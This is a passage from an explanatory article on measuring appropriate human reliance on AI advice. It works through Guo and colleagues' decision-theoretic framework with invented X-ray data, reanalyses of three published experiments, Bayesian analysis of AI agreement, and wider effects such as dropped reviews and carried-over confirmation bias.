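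Even the ideal decision-maker has a RAIR of only 77% (230 ÷ 300) and an RSR of 87% (130 ÷ 150), because she can't know which sharp X-rays A has misread. If a researcher set a target of 100% on both, no user could reach it with the information on the screen.

Guo and colleagues also divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which expresses them as shares of what the person and the AI could gain by combining their judgments. For A the gap is 6.0 units, so the losses are 35% and 90%. They total more than 100% because A's users finish below the baseline.

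Dividing by the gap works badly for B. Someone who knew which side was right in every conflict would earn 76.0 with B, and the baseline is 75.0, so the gap is at most 1 unit. If users can't tell B's good contradictions from its bad ones, the gap is zero and both percentages are undefined. Papers should also report the losses before division.

Confirmed errors affect neither loss, just as they don't affect RAIR or RSR. The framework defines reliance only for disagreements, and the ideal decision-maker can choose only between the two answers she is given. If both are wrong, she is wrong too, which happens in 240 cases with B. But the control group shows that people would correct 72 of those mistakes on a second look, so a careful person could do better than the ideal decision-maker.

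### Three experiments looked at again

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to data from three published experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test, with an AI about as accurate as they were. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and others also saw one of three kinds of explanation.

People working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone, but adding explanations didn't improve their performance further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their payoff very little. Most of the lost payoff came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so Guo and colleagues suggest explanations that help users recognise when the AI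 is likely to fail.

Hindsight can inflate the benchmark too. If every question counts as its own kind of case, the ideal decision-maker picks the right answer whenever the human or the AI has it. For system A, this would raise the benchmark from 81.0 to 90.0 and the users' total loss from 7.5 to 16.5. Guo and colleagues used this higher benchmark in their main analysis. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which lowers the benchmark.

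The second experiment, by Lai and Tan, used fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker did barely better than someone who always followed the AI. This makes the task a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together.

Telling participants the AI's accuracy reduced discrimination loss more than highlighting words in the review did. Guo and colleagues think the accuracy figure helped people tell the AI's good predictions from its bad ones. The figure was the same for every review, so it can't have done this alone, but it may have led people to overrule the AI only when they were very sure of their own answer.

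In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some judged before seeing the AI's prediction, and others saw it with the case. Guo and colleagues found that judging first brought people closer to the appropriate reliance level but made them slightly worse at choosing when to follow the AI. Accuracy was similar in both groups, so comparing accuracy alone wouldn't have revealed these differences.

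### Does the framework ignore wrong advice?

Campagner and colleagues object that Guo and colleagues' measure covers only half of appropriate reliance. They say the measure counts following the AI when it is right, but not rejecting it when it is wrong. Their summary table defines the measure as correct switches divided by all cases, which would be 180 ÷ 1,000 = 18% for A.

That formula doesn't appear in the original paper. The appropriate reliance level there is the share of disagreements in which the ideal decision-maker follows the AI, and she rejects its advice in the rest. In the X-ray example, she rejects A's advice 200 times, 130 of them correctly. If she accepted it all 200 times, her payoff would drop from 81.0 to 75.0. Real users who accept wrong advice also earn less, and the framework counts this as a loss.

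The objection is partly right about the reliance level on its own, which has the usual weakness of a switch fraction. The framework measures discrimination loss separately for this reason.

### What agreement should tell a rational user

Agreement is evidence that you are right only if the AI agrees less often when you are wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much the evidence is worth:

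chance of being right after agreement = (P × R) ÷ (P × R + (1 − P) × W)

P is the chance that the first judgment is right, which is 0.60 for both systems. R is how often the AI agrees with right judgments, and W, the confirmation rate from earlier, is how often it agrees with wrong ones.

For A, R is 0.75 and W is 0.25, so the formula gives 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or 82%, which matches the earlier counts. For B, R is 0.98 and W is 0.60, so it gives 0.59 ÷ 0.83, or 71%.

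The ratio R ÷ W measures the strength of the evidence. It is 3 for A and about 1.6 for B. An AI that always repeated the user's view would have a ratio of 1, so its agreement would be no evidence, however confident it sounded. Hiding the user's answer from the AI prevents this, but it doesn't prevent shared mistakes, which also lower the ratio.

Disagreement, however, is stronger evidence when it comes from B. A first judgment that B contradicts has a 6% chance of being right, compared with 33% for one that A contradicts. If an AI nearly always agrees with the first judgment, its agreement is weak evidence that the judgment is right, but its disagreement is strong evidence that the judgment is wrong.

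When a user is choosing between two answers and would keep a confirmed answer anyway, this matters only if she can also check. Suppose an extra scan costs 25 units and always reveals the truth, and a wrong answer loses 100 units. The scan is worth ordering if the answer she would otherwise give has more than a 25% chance of being wrong.

| Invented data | A agrees | A disagrees | B agrees | B disagrees |
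|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per 1,000 | 550 | 450 | 830 | 170 |
| Best answer without a scan | Her own | A's | Her own | B's |
| Chance that this answer is wrong | 18% | 33% | 29% | 6% |
| Is the scan worth 25 units? | No | Yes | Yes | No |

With A, a rational user orders a scan when the AI disagrees with her. With B, she should order one when it agrees, because B's agreement leaves her less sure than its disagreement does.

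Without AI, she would scan everyone and earn 75.0 units per decision. Using the right rule for each system, she earns 78.75 with A and 78.25 with B, before any deduction for reading. If she uses A's rule with B, scanning only when it disagrees with her, she earns 71.75, which is less than she would earn without AI. The hospital rule that Rosenbacke criticised, which calls for another opinion only after a disagreement, has the same weakness with a system like B.

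### How much useful information the advice contains

In their 2025 paper, Guo and colleagues turn this reasoning into a measure of what a piece of information could add to the decisions people already make:

complementary information value = ideal payoff using both the decisions and the new information − ideal payoff using the decisions alone

In the invented data, the ideal user earns 60 units from her first judgments alone and 75 with the advice as well, so the value of the advice is 15 for both systems. When the scan is also an option, that value falls to 3.75 for A and 3.25 for B. By this measure, B's advice contains almost as much useful information as A's. B's users get less from it because they don't respond as an ideal user would when it agrees or disagrees with their first judgments.

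Their reanalysis of an experiment on detecting deepfake videos found a similar gap between the information people had and the information they used. The AI's predictions carried about 65% of the possible information value, and people's unaided decisions carried about 15%. Decisions people made with the AI's help carried only about 30%.

The team also ran an experiment in which people made decisions with different AI models and explanations. People improved more over working alone when the model had more information that their own decisions lacked. They improved further when a standard explanation of how each feature affected the prediction came with a second one showing which features added something to human judgment. *ComplLLM* (2026) extends the idea by training a language model to read a text and point out useful information that the existing decisions haven't used.

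These values are upper limits. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), which presents an earlier version of the method, acknowledges that the method measures what an ideal decision-maker could gain. A real user of B would need to know its confirmation rate to learn to distrust its agreement, and her screen doesn't show that rate.

### Effects beyond the single case

In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluations of medical AI often fail to show when it is useful to clinicians, because they focus on trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task. Net decision value can include wider effects, but only if evaluators measure them.

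One example is a check that people stop making. Suppose a second doctor normally reviews each report, which reduces the average cost of a mistake from 200 units to 100. With the AI, the hospital drops this review whenever the first doctor and the AI agree. Mistakes in those cases then cost 200 units, while the control group's mistakes in the same cases still cost 100. Before subtracting the reading cost, A's value falls from +4.5 to −5.5 units per decision, and B's falls from +0.3 to −23.7. If each dropped review saves 10 units, A breaks even and B still loses 15.4 units per decision.

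The losses are larger than in the earlier example with double stakes because the AI's agreement itself makes mistakes more harmful here, whereas in that example they were twice as harmful in both groups. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) suggests that the right use of AI advice may depend on the stakes, how easily a decision can be reversed, the resources needed for checking and whether outside experts are available. A hospital that can recall a patient the next day loses less by skipping a review than one that operates the same afternoon.

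An AI can also add value by saving time. If B saved 2 units per case by letting doctors finish sooner, instead of losing 1, its net value would be +2.3 despite the negligible gain in accuracy. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) describes a theory that over-reliance can be a strategic choice, in which users weigh the effort of engaging with advice against the benefit. Such a choice can be reasonable. In the example above, skipping the 25-unit scan when A agrees with the doctor is the right decision, even though it leaves 100 errors uncorrected.

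Confidence may carry over into later decisions. Campagner and colleagues link the AI's confirmation, even of a correct answer, to a risk of confirmation bias in later cases. A doctor whom the AI has repeatedly told she is right may look less carefully at the next X-ray, and one whose mistake the AI repeats may learn to make it again. If one in ten of B's 240 confirmed errors led to one further mistake, the loss would be 2.4 units per decision, eight times B's gain before the reading cost is subtracted.

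As with the bail hearings, randomising by case would largely miss such a carry-over. To detect it, researchers would have to assign each doctor to work with or without the AI for weeks, then compare the two groups' first judgments on new cases.
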